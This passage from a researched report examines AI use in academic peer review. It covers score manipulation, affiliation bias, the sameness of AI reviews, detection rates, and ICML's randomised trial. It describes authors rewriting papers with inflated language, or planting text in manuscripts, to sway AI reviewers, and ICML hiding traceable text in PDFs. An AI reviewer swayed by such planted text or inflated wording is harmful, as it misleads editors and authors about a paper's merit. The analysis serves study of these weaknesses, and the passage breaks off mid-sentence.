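Baumann and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise a paper's AI review score without doing more science. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper's source file and its first AI review, asked for a rewrite, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the new version. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the score rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

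The researchers' analysis of the changes suggests that most of the rewritten papers' half-point gain did not reflect clearer writing. The rewrites added words such as "robust" and "consistent", and many of the more substantial additions were interpretations that the experiments did not support. No experts rated the papers before and after, so the rewrites may have made them somewhat more readable.

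*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested the effect of wording on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the reviewers. Guo cites it as finding that confident phrasing raises scores. Frank statements of limitations, though, seem to do little harm to a paper's score. When Guo deleted such statements from 21 papers, the percentiles from the GPT models and Opus 5.5 fell by about one point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

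Authors can also plant text in a manuscript to sway any model that reads it. An expert who receives the AI-drafted review sees only the final manuscript. They may notice inflated language, but without a score for an earlier version, they can't tell how much that language raised the AI's score.

### Favour to famous institutions

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in a controlled experiment whether a model favours well-known universities. The researchers took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the real authors with invented names and one of four affiliations: Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State University, or California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then acted as editor and reviewer. Because it keeps no memory between requests, the researchers could submit the same paper thousands of times, changing only the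 authors, and they collected 402,500 responses.

Papers from the two less famous universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The clearest exception was women at those universities, who received more rejections relative to men than women at Harvard and Stanford did. Showing any author identity reduced rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

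GPT-4o-mini is several generations old, and results from other tests differ. Alharbi found no effect of affiliation, with Qwen2.5-VL giving average scores of 7.44 for prestigious universities and 7.38 for invented obscure ones. However, an invented name may not carry the same associations as a real university with a low ranking. Howell and colleagues also describe an audit of nine models on machine-learning papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. The bias was sometimes faint in the rating a model printed but clearer in the probabilities it gave to the possible ratings. Two papers could both receive a 6 even though the model gave a 7 a much higher probability for the one from Harvard, and a reader comparing the two reviews would miss the difference.

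Removing the authors' names helps, but models sometimes recognise a paper without them. GPT-4o-mini identified the real authors of six of the ten *PNAS* papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. In Guo's tests, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers from their titles and named the right first author all 27 times it gave a name. It recognised only 2 of 30 papers still under review, so the risk is greatest for papers that have circulated for a while, such as those resubmitted after a rejection.

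### Reviews that resemble one another

A venue asks several people to review a paper because they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues measured how much AI reviews differ from one another. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then calculated how closely the lists match, with identical reviews scoring 1.

| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
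|---|---|---|
| Same paper, different reviewers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, agents using GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Different papers, actual ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

The first three rows come from the 60 papers that the agents reviewed, and the last from all 75,800 reviews at the conference. The difference in the last row is much smaller, under a third of a standard deviation, but its "human" group includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help. The agents all worked from a single prompt, which probably exaggerates how similar AI reviews are in practice, since real reviewers use different models and prompts.

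Some of the repetition in AI reviews is easy to see, but only by comparing many of them. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The question is a good one to ask about a single method, so none of the hundreds of reviewers who receive it in a draft has a reason to delete it.

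Defenders of AI reviews can point out that human reviewers are a poor standard. At ICLR 2027, the rank correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, and *Second Opinions or Echoes?* finds that a single model agrees with human reviewers as well as another human does. But Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel when an editor combines the reviews, whereas models tend to make the same errors.

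Suppose each reviewer's score has an error with variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n.

With ρ = 0.1, three people have a variance of 0.40. Eight models with ρ = 0.3 have a variance of 0.39, so they are worth about three people even though each model is as accurate as a person. Adding more models can never bring the variance below 0.30, but five people are enough to do so. These values of ρ are illustrative, but the study's results fit the pattern. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human ones, and eight models predicted human ratings only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. None of six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

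Shared errors can also mislead whoever reads the reviews next. Newsroom America describes a paper that a conference had rejected. Nine AI systems acting as area chairs all voted to accept it after reading AI reviews, but most voted to reject it after reading the original human reviews. With AI reviews, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% with human reviews. A human area chair might be more sceptical, but would see the same agreement among the reviews and could easily take it for confirmation.

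### Checks on one draft and checks across many

An expert checking an AI-drafted review can remove false statements and correct the weight given to true ones. The expert can add flaws the draft missed only by reading the paper as though there were no draft. More careful checking doesn't help with the other faults, because the evidence for them is in reviews the expert never sees.

| Fault | What a reviewer can do with one draft | What a venue can do across many reviews |
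|---|---|---|
| False statement | Check it against the paper and delete it | Audit a sample to estimate the error rate |
| Wrong weight | Reorder or drop points, given knowledge of the field | Compare verdicts on papers of known standing |
| Missing flaw | Read the paper independently | Plant errors and count those found |
| Score too high or low | Ignore it and score the paper alone | Rescore a fixed set of papers with each model version |
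| Gain from rewriting | Discount inflated language | Score papers before and after a rewrite |
| Favour to institutions | Hide the authors' names from the model | Submit the same paper under different affiliations |
| Sameness | Add points of their own | Measure overlap between reviews |

A venue can easily avoid some of these problems. AAAI-26 left scores out of its AI reviews, although the criticisms can still be too harsh or too lenient. If a venue wants scores, relative ones are more reliable. When Guo selected the top 30% of papers by each Opus version's own percentiles, the two versions agreed on 83% of 56 papers, compared with 57% when Guo used their raw ratings. Chance alone would have produced 58% agreement on the top 30%. This method requires a batch of papers, so a reviewer with one draft can't use it.

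Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test any AI system for resistance to manipulation and for false alarms before using it, and to publish its prompts and model versions. A conference can do this for a system it runs itself, but not for drafts that reviewers produce in their own accounts with prompts nobody records. Even the hidden instructions in the software around a model can change its recommendations. When Guo replaced Anthropic's instructions with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 placed on the accept side fell from 82% to 57%. A venue that lets reviewers choose their own tools can ask them to check the facts in a draft, but it has little chance of finding out whether the drafts lean toward acceptance or rejection.

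## How reviewers use and check language models in practice

Reviewers generate most AI drafts in their personal accounts, where nobody else sees what the model wrote or how much of it they kept. The evidence therefore comes mainly from software that looks for machine-like wording in finished reviews and from reviewers' self-reports.

### How common machine-written reviews are

Liang and colleagues (2024) made the first large estimate, using reviews from soon after ChatGPT's release. They estimated how much of each conference's review text a model had substantially modified, without classifying individual reviews. Kim and colleagues give the range from that study as 6.5% to 16.9%, depending on the conference. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) gives the share as 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP, and reports no significant sign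 of ChatGPT in the *Nature* group's journals.

Those figures are now out of date. Shen and Wang trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and imitations from a DeepSeek model, then applied it unchanged to reviews from later years. It flagged two of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022 and none of 1,887 from 2023, but 7.3% of those from 2024 and 20.0% of those from 2025. At *Nature Communications* the share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% (50 of 406 reviews) in 2025. The journal numbers are small, but they are good evidence that the practice has spread beyond machine learning. Because the detector was trained on imitations from only one model, it may miss reviews written by other models.

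The best-known count of AI-generated reviews comes from the company that sells Pangram. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's detection software on all of the roughly 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026. It labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. When Emi tested the software on reviews from 2022, it labelled no human review as fully AI-generated. Even at Pangram's general false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag fewer than eight reviews across the conference.

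Detectors flagged 20% of reviews at ICLR 2025 and 21% at ICLR 2026, but the two figures come from different detectors, so they don't establish that use levelled off. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that a third detector, MELD, flagged about 45% of the 2026 reviews. MELD flags text that a model generated or edited, so it counts more reviews than Pangram's strictest category, the source of the 21% figure.

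| Reviews | Method | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang's estimate for the whole conference | Sentences that a model substantially modified | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Classifier trained on 2021 reviews | AI-generated reviews | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | Same classifier | AI-generated reviews | 20.0% |
| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Same method, trained on the journal's reviews | AI-generated reviews | 12.3% |
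| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over 50% |
| ICLR 2026 | MELD | Reviews that a model generated or edited | About 45% |

Surveys can reveal AI use that leaves no trace in a review's text. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers, and *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools and that many rely on them to draft reports. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) puts the survey's rate at 77% in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, and at 61% among early-career researchers. Journals with different pools of reviewers could therefore see very different levels of use.

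IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, found a lower rate in its 2025 survey, where about a third of 348 researchers used AI in reviewing. The difference may partly reflect what people count as use. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* quotes an IOP respondent who wrote "I do not use AI for peer review" and then listed reading and checking references as exceptions. Respondents were less comfortable with AI in the reviews they received. Only 19% disagreed that they would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write reports on manuscripts they had written themselves.

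### What a detector's label shows

A reviewer might spend six hours on a paper and have a model turn rough notes into prose, or might upload the PDF and paste in whatever the model returns. A detector may label both reviews as AI-generated because the model produced most of the wording. If a reviewer asks a model for the paper's weaknesses but writes them up by hand, the detector will probably label the review "human-written", even though most of the analysis came from the model.

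Gusev measured part of this problem. MELD flagged all of 5,000 reviews that models had generated and at most 0.4% of the reviews from any venue before 2023. But it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews after GPT-6 Luna had polished their language. Suppose MELD flags every generated review, 39.5% of polished ones and none of the rest. If it flags 45% of a conference's reviews, the share that models generated could be as high as 45%, if nobody polished anything, or as low as 9%, if people wrote all the other reviews and had a model polish them:

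0.09 + 0.91 × 0.395 ≈ 0.45.

Another polishing tool would give a different range. Pangram's software reduces the uncertainty by sorting reviews into five grades: fully human, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited and fully AI-generated. These grades still describe how much of the wording came from a model. They don't show who came up with the criticisms, which may all be the reviewer's own even in a heavily edited review. A chatbot may also have supplied the main objection in a lightly edited one.

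The boundary between editing and writing is also blurred. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models edit human reviews at four levels of intensity. The average similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, was 0.98 after the lightest edit and 0.68 after the heaviest. A reviewer could describe either edit as using a model to "improve" the text.

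Yu and colleagues also tested 18 open-source detectors on reviews written by 2024 models. Most missed many of the AI reviews when set strictly enough to avoid false accusations. Their own method has a model review the same paper, then checks how close the submitted review is in meaning. Because it compares meaning as well as wording, it might catch a reviewer who retypes a model's objections, but it might also flag one who noticed the same obvious flaws unaided. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to pick out suspicious reviews and left area chairs and more senior chairs to identify the bad ones.

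Evidence of whether the reviewer or the model assessed a paper has to come from the content of the reviews. Emi found that scores rose with the degree of AI involvement, and argues that reviewers who used a model only for wording would have given the same scores as other reviewers. This suggests that models influenced the scores, but reviewers who use a model may differ from others to begin with. A novice, or someone reviewing outside their speciality, might be both more lenient and more likely to want help.

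Gusev compared the criticisms in reviews of the same paper, using a model to list the problems each review raised and match those that appeared in more than one. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR 2026 and 2027, the overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher for pairs of reviews that MELD flagged than for unflagged pairs on the same paper.

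Similar wording could make two reviews easier to match, so Gusev also had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their substance. Polishing the reviews raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9. MELD also doesn't simply pick out people who raise common objections. When Gusev took the 45% of reviews with the highest MELD scores in each year before ChatGPT and treated them as flagged, the gap was close to zero or negative. Models therefore probably supplied some of the criticisms in the flagged reviews. The comparison can't prove this, because people who write flagged reviews may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

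Overlap across all ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 5.5 new problems to those in the first two, down from 6.1. Overlap also rose between reviews that MELD did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have taken criticisms from a model and put them in their own words, but Gusev leaves open how much of the rise this explains. Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found another possible sign of this. AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix, and the share of such criticisms in a sample of actual ICLR reviews rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027.

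### What ICML's reviewers used models for

ICML's survey, which Kim and colleagues ran in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of what reviewers do with language models. Of its 1,486 responses, 1,311 came from reviewers, 50.5% of whom had used a model. The rate was 91.5% under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the conservative one, which prohibited any use.

Most of this use was light. Across both policies, 73.8% of users had a model edit or polish text they had written, 66.5% used one to understand the paper, and 37.5% used one to review related work. The permissive policy allowed all three uses. The table shows what else reviewers under that policy reported.

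| Use | Share of permissive-policy reviewers | Status under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Prohibited |
| Expanding notes or bullet points into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Prohibited |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering authors' replies | 15.3% | Not addressed |
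| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Prohibited |
| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

At least one prohibited use was reported by 36.5% of permissive-policy reviewers. The debate over AI drafts mostly concerns the 16.2% (about 69 people) who had a model draft an outline or parts of the review. The results don't show how much of the draft they kept in the review. The 22.8% who had a model expand their notes are a less clear case. They supplied the criticisms, but a model that turns five words into a paragraph has to add reasons and examples, which the reviewer may never have had in mind.

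Kim and colleagues also asked users whether any of their use might have been inappropriate. Those who thought so mostly blamed heavy workloads, lack of time, and uncertainty about what help is acceptable. Many said they had relied on a model more than they intended because they felt overwhelmed. Another said they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Such remarks suggest that some reviewers defer to the model, and that some of them notice it. Survey comments can't show how often this happens, and reviewers who deferred without noticing would have had nothing to report.

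Area chairs used models about as often as reviewers did. Of the 160 who responded, 75 had used one, although ICML had given them no specific guidance. Among the 72 who described their use, 47.2% polished their writing and 45.8% had a model synthesise a paper's reviews during the discussion. The second group is about a fifth of all the area chairs who responded. Many reviews also came from models, and when an area chair has a model summarise such reviews, the recommendation can repeat a model-generated criticism that nobody has checked against the paper.

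### Admitted use and detected use

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the conference's reviews through Pangram. It classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the conservative policy and 37.0% under the permissive one, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. The results also varied with reviewers' own preferences.

| Reviewer's preference | Assigned policy | Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written |
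|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | 59.0% |
| Either | Conservative | 47.4% |
| Either | Permissive | 37.0% |
| Permissive | Permissive | 29.0% |

These figures make it possible to test the survey. Polishing is the most common use that leaves machine wording in a review. If 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers used a model and 73.8% of users polished with it, then about

0.915 × 0.738 = 0.68, or 68%,

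of their reviews should contain such wording. Pangram found it in 63% to 71%, depending on the reviewer's preference. The match is partly luck, because detectors miss some polished text and other uses leave traces as well, but it suggests that permissive-policy reviewers described their use fairly accurately.

For the conservative policy, the same calculation predicts 17% (0.225 × 0.738), but Pangram found AI wording in 41% to 53% of the reviews. Even if every reviewer who admitted using a language model had left a trace, they would account for at most about half of those reviews. General inaccuracy in the detector probably doesn't explain the gap, since the figures agree where use was permitted. Some of the gap may come from spelling and grammar checkers, which the policy allowed and which now often run on language models. The survey also excluded people ICML had caught breaking the ban,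 but they made up only 1% to 2% of reviewers.

The simplest explanation is that many people who broke the ban either didn't answer the survey or didn't admit it, even anonymously. Concealing AI use appears to be common at work. Kim and colleagues cite a study of more than 48,000 employees in which over half reported concealing their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. About one in ten ICML reviewers also said in the survey that they were unsure which policy they had been under. They may have forgotten after two months, or they may have preferred not to say.

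### How carefully reviewers say they check

Of the users who answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified the model's output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". If their answers are accurate, over-reliance, at least in the sense of accepting wrong output without looking at it, should be fairly rare at ICML.

The rate among all reviewers is probably lower than this figure. About 7% of ICML's reviewers took part, and winners of the top reviewing award were overrepresented and more likely than others to say that they had checked extremely carefully. When Kim and colleagues reweighted the sample by award to estimate rule-breaking, the estimates changed only slightly, to 23.3% under the conservative policy and 35.9% under the permissive one. But reweighting can't correct for reluctance to admit carelessness, or for conscientious reviewers within each award group being more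 willing to answer.

Careful checking also involves different amounts of work for different tasks. A reviewer can check a polished paragraph in a minute by comparing it with what they meant, but checking a list of weaknesses takes much longer. Most users in the survey had polished text and far fewer had asked for criticisms, so the 83.7% reflects the easier kind of checking more than the harder kind. Neither kind reveals flaws the model did not mention.

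Kim and colleagues also asked these users how far they stood behind the claims in their reviews. 82.6% stood behind all the substantive claims, and half of that group stood behind the minor details too. The other 17.4%, or about 114 people, would not vouch for every substantive claim, even though they had submitted their reviews under a policy that made them responsible for everything in them. The question went only to people who had used a model. Some reviewers who write hurriedly without one would presumably give the same answer, so the 17.4% does not measure harm from AI.

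Users were positive about the effects.

| Effect of using a model, as users saw it | Increased | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 12.5% | 76.3% |
| Effort | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| Quality of the review | 76.2% | 3.4% |
| Confidence in their evaluation | 57.2% | 3.8% |
| Sense of ownership | 20.3% | 11.1% |

The gain in confidence is poor evidence that the reviews got better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a computer-science conference in which Shah found no correlation between reviewers' confidence or self-rated expertise and the quality of their reviews, judged by criteria such as the absence of false claims. They also cite Shah for a test in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If reviewers are bad at judging their own reviews, they are probably not much better at judging how well they have checked a model's comments. More confidence might even lead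 them to check less.

Ownership changed least, with 68.6% reporting no difference. Respondents' comments suggest that they defined it differently. Some considered a review theirs if the analysis had come from them, while others considered it theirs if they could personally defend every claim. Supporters of AI drafts have the second definition in mind, which allows a reviewer to own a criticism that first came from a model. The first definition rules that out, however carefully the reviewer checks the criticism.

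### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If reviewers check as carefully as they say, the checking should take time. *Envisioning the Future of Peer Review*, a 2025 user study by Chen, Brumby and Cox, examined this for reviewing with ChatGPT. According to a summary in the later ICLR study by Chen and colleagues, which Brumby and Cox co-wrote, ChatGPT helped participants summarise the paper, phrase their points and articulate their judgements. It also made them more confident, and they found the work less burdensome. But the whole review took no less time, because they had to verify what ChatGPT had written.

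This result contrasts with ICML's survey, in which three-quarters of users reported saving time. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since polishing needs little verification. Models also improved between the two studies, and people who know they are being studied may check more than they would alone before a deadline. People may also remember a task as shorter if it felt easier, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

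A less comfortable explanation is that some of ICML's reviewers saved time by skipping the checking that Chen, Brumby and Cox's participants did. The survey can't rule this out. The user study is a mixed result for supporters of AI drafts. It suggests that people do check when they take the task seriously, but that venues that expect this checking shouldn't also expect reviews to take less time. The benefit would have to come from better reviews or less tired reviewers.

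### What reviewers accept after checking

*FactReview* (2026) records individual decisions to accept or reject a point, which surveys don't, though on a small scale. The paper introduces a tool that extracts a manuscript's claims and tests them, sometimes by running code. The tool's developers recruited ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience to assess 36 papers, with three students on each. The students listed and judged the claims themselves before seeing the machines' findings.

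Some machine findings did not appear in the students' own reports. After checking the manuscript and the evidence, the students accepted 84.6% of these findings from FactReview and 72.9% from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The comparison was blind, so the students could not favour a tool by name. The 12-point difference suggests that they judged the findings by their content and did not simply approve everything.

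An acceptance rate still has the weakness of the "share kept" in the example of the ten-point draft. Students who checked perfectly would accept 84.6% of the findings if the tool was right 84.6% of the time. If it was right only 80% of the time, students who accepted 90% of its correct findings and 63% of its wrong ones would produce the same figure:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.63 = 0.846.

In the first case there is no over-reliance, and in the second the students let through nearly two-thirds of the errors. They also worked under better conditions than most reviewers do, because they had formed their own view first, had the evidence in front of them, and knew that their task was to check.

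Kim and colleagues suggest that conferences could learn more by providing the model themselves and recording the prompts and outputs with the finished reviews. For the 16.2% of reviewers under the permissive policy who had a model draft an outline or parts of a review, these records would show which criticisms came from the model and which of those the reviewer deleted. Someone who knows the paper would still have to judge which criticisms should have been deleted.

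## Whether AI assistance changes the reviewer's judgement

Some ICML reviewers said in the conference's survey that a model had influenced their verdicts, but they couldn't know what they would have concluded without it. Measuring its influence requires comparing similar reviewers who judge similar papers with and without a model. ICML did this in 2026 by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to its two policies on AI use. Other researchers have compared AI-assisted and human reviews after the fact, but the reviewers in those studies chose whether to use a model, so a difference in scores may come from the kind of reviewer who uses one.

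### ICML's randomised trial

Kim and colleagues ran two randomisations. The first covered the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy, under which reviewers could use a language model to understand a paper and polish their reviews. The researchers moved a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative policy, which banned language models, and kept the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

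The second covered reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 of these reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one, which let them use a model. They then compared the two groups' scores within each of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. This design should keep differences in the papers or the reviewers' habits from favouring either group.

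The last column of the table gives the average difference (permissive minus conservative) within those 940 papers, with its 95% interval. Area chairs' ratings of review quality, adjusted for how generously each chair usually rates, run from −2.5 to 2.5.

| Outcome | Papers moved to the conservative policy | Papers kept under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper |
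|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chairs' rating | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

Decisions, scores and confidence hardly differed between the policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison of papers but not in the comparison of reviewers, which had ratings for 560 of the 940 papers.

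The comparison of papers is harder to interpret because the policy also changed who did the reviewing. Papers under the conservative policy went only to reviewers working under the ban. Papers under the permissive policy could also go to reviewers who were allowed to use a model, and ICML's totals suggest that these reviewers wrote about six in ten of those papers' reviews. Some of them had asked for the permissive policy, and they may be more lenient or harsher than other reviewers whether or not they use a model. The comparison of reviewers avoids this problem, but it covers fewer reviews and only people willing to work under either policy.

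Neither policy allowed AI drafts, so the trial compared a ban with permission for light help, and some reviewers broke the rules under each policy. In the survey, 16.2% of permissive-policy reviewers said they had a model draft an outline or parts of a review anyway. ICML also hid text in its PDFs to leave traces in the output of any model that read them. These traces appeared in 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy. The method catches only some uploads, but its results suggest that wholesale copying was not much more common under one policy than the other. A conference choosing between these two policies can accept the trial's results with little adjustment, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when a reviewer starts from a model's draft.

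### Adjusting for partial compliance

The policy could change a review only if it changed what the reviewer did. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews from the randomised conservative group as human-written and 35.4% of those from the permissive group, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. If the policy affected scores only through those 12.8 reviews in every hundred, then

effect of using a model = effect of the policy ÷ share of reviews the policy changed.

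That gives 0.002 ÷ 0.128, or about 0.02 points. The interval runs from −0.067 ÷ 0.128 to 0.071 ÷ 0.128, or roughly −0.5 to 0.6 points on ICML's six-point scale. Papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a half-point shift would matter a great deal to a borderline paper. The near-zero result for the policy is therefore compatible with a fairly large effect on the reviewers who changed their behaviour.

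This rough calculation rests on several assumptions. The policy must affect scores only by changing whether reviewers used a model, and not, for instance, by irritating those who had to do without. The ban must not have led any reviewer to use a model. Pangram must also detect the kind of use that matters, which it can't do when reviewers write up a model's ideas by hand. The result applies only to reviewers whose use of a model depended on the policy. It doesn't cover those who would have used one under either policy, and they may rely on it most.

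The 12.8-point figure is also an estimate, based on 500 reviews in each group, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. The table shows how the range of possible effects depends on which value is used.

| Assumed share of reviews that the policy changed | Source of the figure | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | Low end of the Pangram estimate | −1.0 to 1.1 |
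| 12.8% | Pangram's central estimate | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| 16.2% | Survey: drafting under the permissive policy, assuming none under the ban | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 69.0% | Survey: any admitted use, 91.5% against 22.5% | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks because reviewers under the ban had reason to hide their use, so the true difference was probably smaller than 69 points. The third row applies if only drafts affect scores, and its range would be wider still because some reviewers under the ban surely had drafts too. On these figures, an AI draft could have changed the average score of the reviewers who used one by nearly half a point without the trial detecting it.

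Comparing papers gives a narrower range. Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews as human-written for the papers that ICML moved to the conservative policy, compared with 37.0% for those under the permissive policy. The same calculation on the papers' average scores puts the effect between about −0.1 and 0.2 points. That would make a large shift unlikely, but the calculation also assumes that the two sets of reviewers were equally lenient, which the random assignment of papers doesn't guarantee.

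An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Guo found that some models place most papers on the accept side and others almost none, so one reviewer might raise a score after consulting one model while a colleague lowered it after consulting another. Kim and colleagues did compare the full distribution of papers' scores and found no significant difference. If reviewers of the same paper had relied heavily on similar drafts, their errors would have cancelled out less and papers' average scores would have varied more. Instead, the standard deviation was slightly smaller under the permissive policy (0.72 against 0.74). But models that give nearly every paper a middling score would reduce that variation, so the two effects could offset each other.

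### Different reviews of the same paper

Observational studies have found that AI-assisted reviews give higher scores. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. They compared reviews of the same paper so differences between papers couldn't explain the result. Across 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones, scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.19. When the two kinds of review gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

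A detector could produce such a gap by itself if it tends to mistake praise for AI writing. The words that GPTZero associated most strongly with AI assistance included "commendable" and "excels". But it flagged only 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT and 17.4% of those from 2024, so about one in ten of the flagged 2024 reviews was probably a false alarm. These false alarms would have had to score 1.4 points above other human reviews to account for the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

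Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. They used a larger dataset of over 125,000 paper-review pairs from recent editions of ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted the text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%.

AI-assisted reviews at ICLR first seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. They scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points remained when Sharma and colleagues adjusted for each paper's research area. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had both AI-assisted and human reviews. The AI-assisted reviews were still more lenient, by 0.24 points for ordinary papers and 0.34 for AI-assisted ones, but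 the remaining difference of 0.10 could have been chance (p = 0.058). Most of the apparent favouritism had come from differences between the papers.

Comparing reviews of the same paper does not control for differences between reviewers, so the leniency may come from the kind of person who asks a model for help rather than from the help itself. *The AI Review Lottery* also acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish polishing a finished review from copying a model's review, which may have quite different effects.

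*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares reviews of ICLR 2026 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one entirely by a model. Excluding AI-polished reviews makes the contrast cleaner, but the reviewers still decided for themselves whether to have a model write the review. Those who did probably differ more from their colleagues than people who only ask for help with grammar.

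Only the ICML trial randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, and it found almost no difference in scores. This result does not rule out that AI assistance caused part of the gaps at ICLR. Those gaps of 0.14 and 0.24 points correspond to about 0.08 and 0.13 points on ICML's shorter scale, well within the range of −0.5 to 0.6. The models had also changed by 2026. The studies are compatible with the models of 2023 and 2024 either raising scores slightly or having no effect on them.

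### Leniency towards weak papers

The gap is concentrated among weaker papers, which is more worrying than its average size. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the reserved review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human ones. For better papers the gap was close to zero. Russo Latona and colleagues similarly found a gap of 0.45 points on papers that another reviewer had given the lowest possible score. Both studies include the ICLR 2024 reviews, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

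If scores rise for weak papers but not for strong ones, they distinguish the two less well. Scores in human reviews matched ICLR's final decision 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for AI-assisted reviews. Where the reserved review gave a 5, just below the acceptance threshold, 91.6% of the mismatches among AI-assisted reviews were recommendations to accept papers that ICLR rejected. Conference decisions are inconsistent, so some of these recommendations may have been right.

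*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also reports that the leniency disappears among accepted papers, but that result is less informative. Reviewers' scores help decide which papers are accepted, so a paper with one harsh review is less likely to appear in the sample. Comparing only accepted papers would therefore shrink many kinds of score gaps. Reserving one review as a measure of quality avoids this problem because the researchers don't select papers by the scores they are comparing.

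Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025 without human involvement. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. For ordinary papers, its ratings were 1.62 points higher than those of human reviewers, while ratings in real AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher. They conclude that people moderate the model's high ratings.

A rough calculation shows why that conclusion may be too comfortable. If every AI-assisted reviewer had seen a rating like GPT-4o's, and the rating caused the whole 0.24-point gap, the average weight of advice would be

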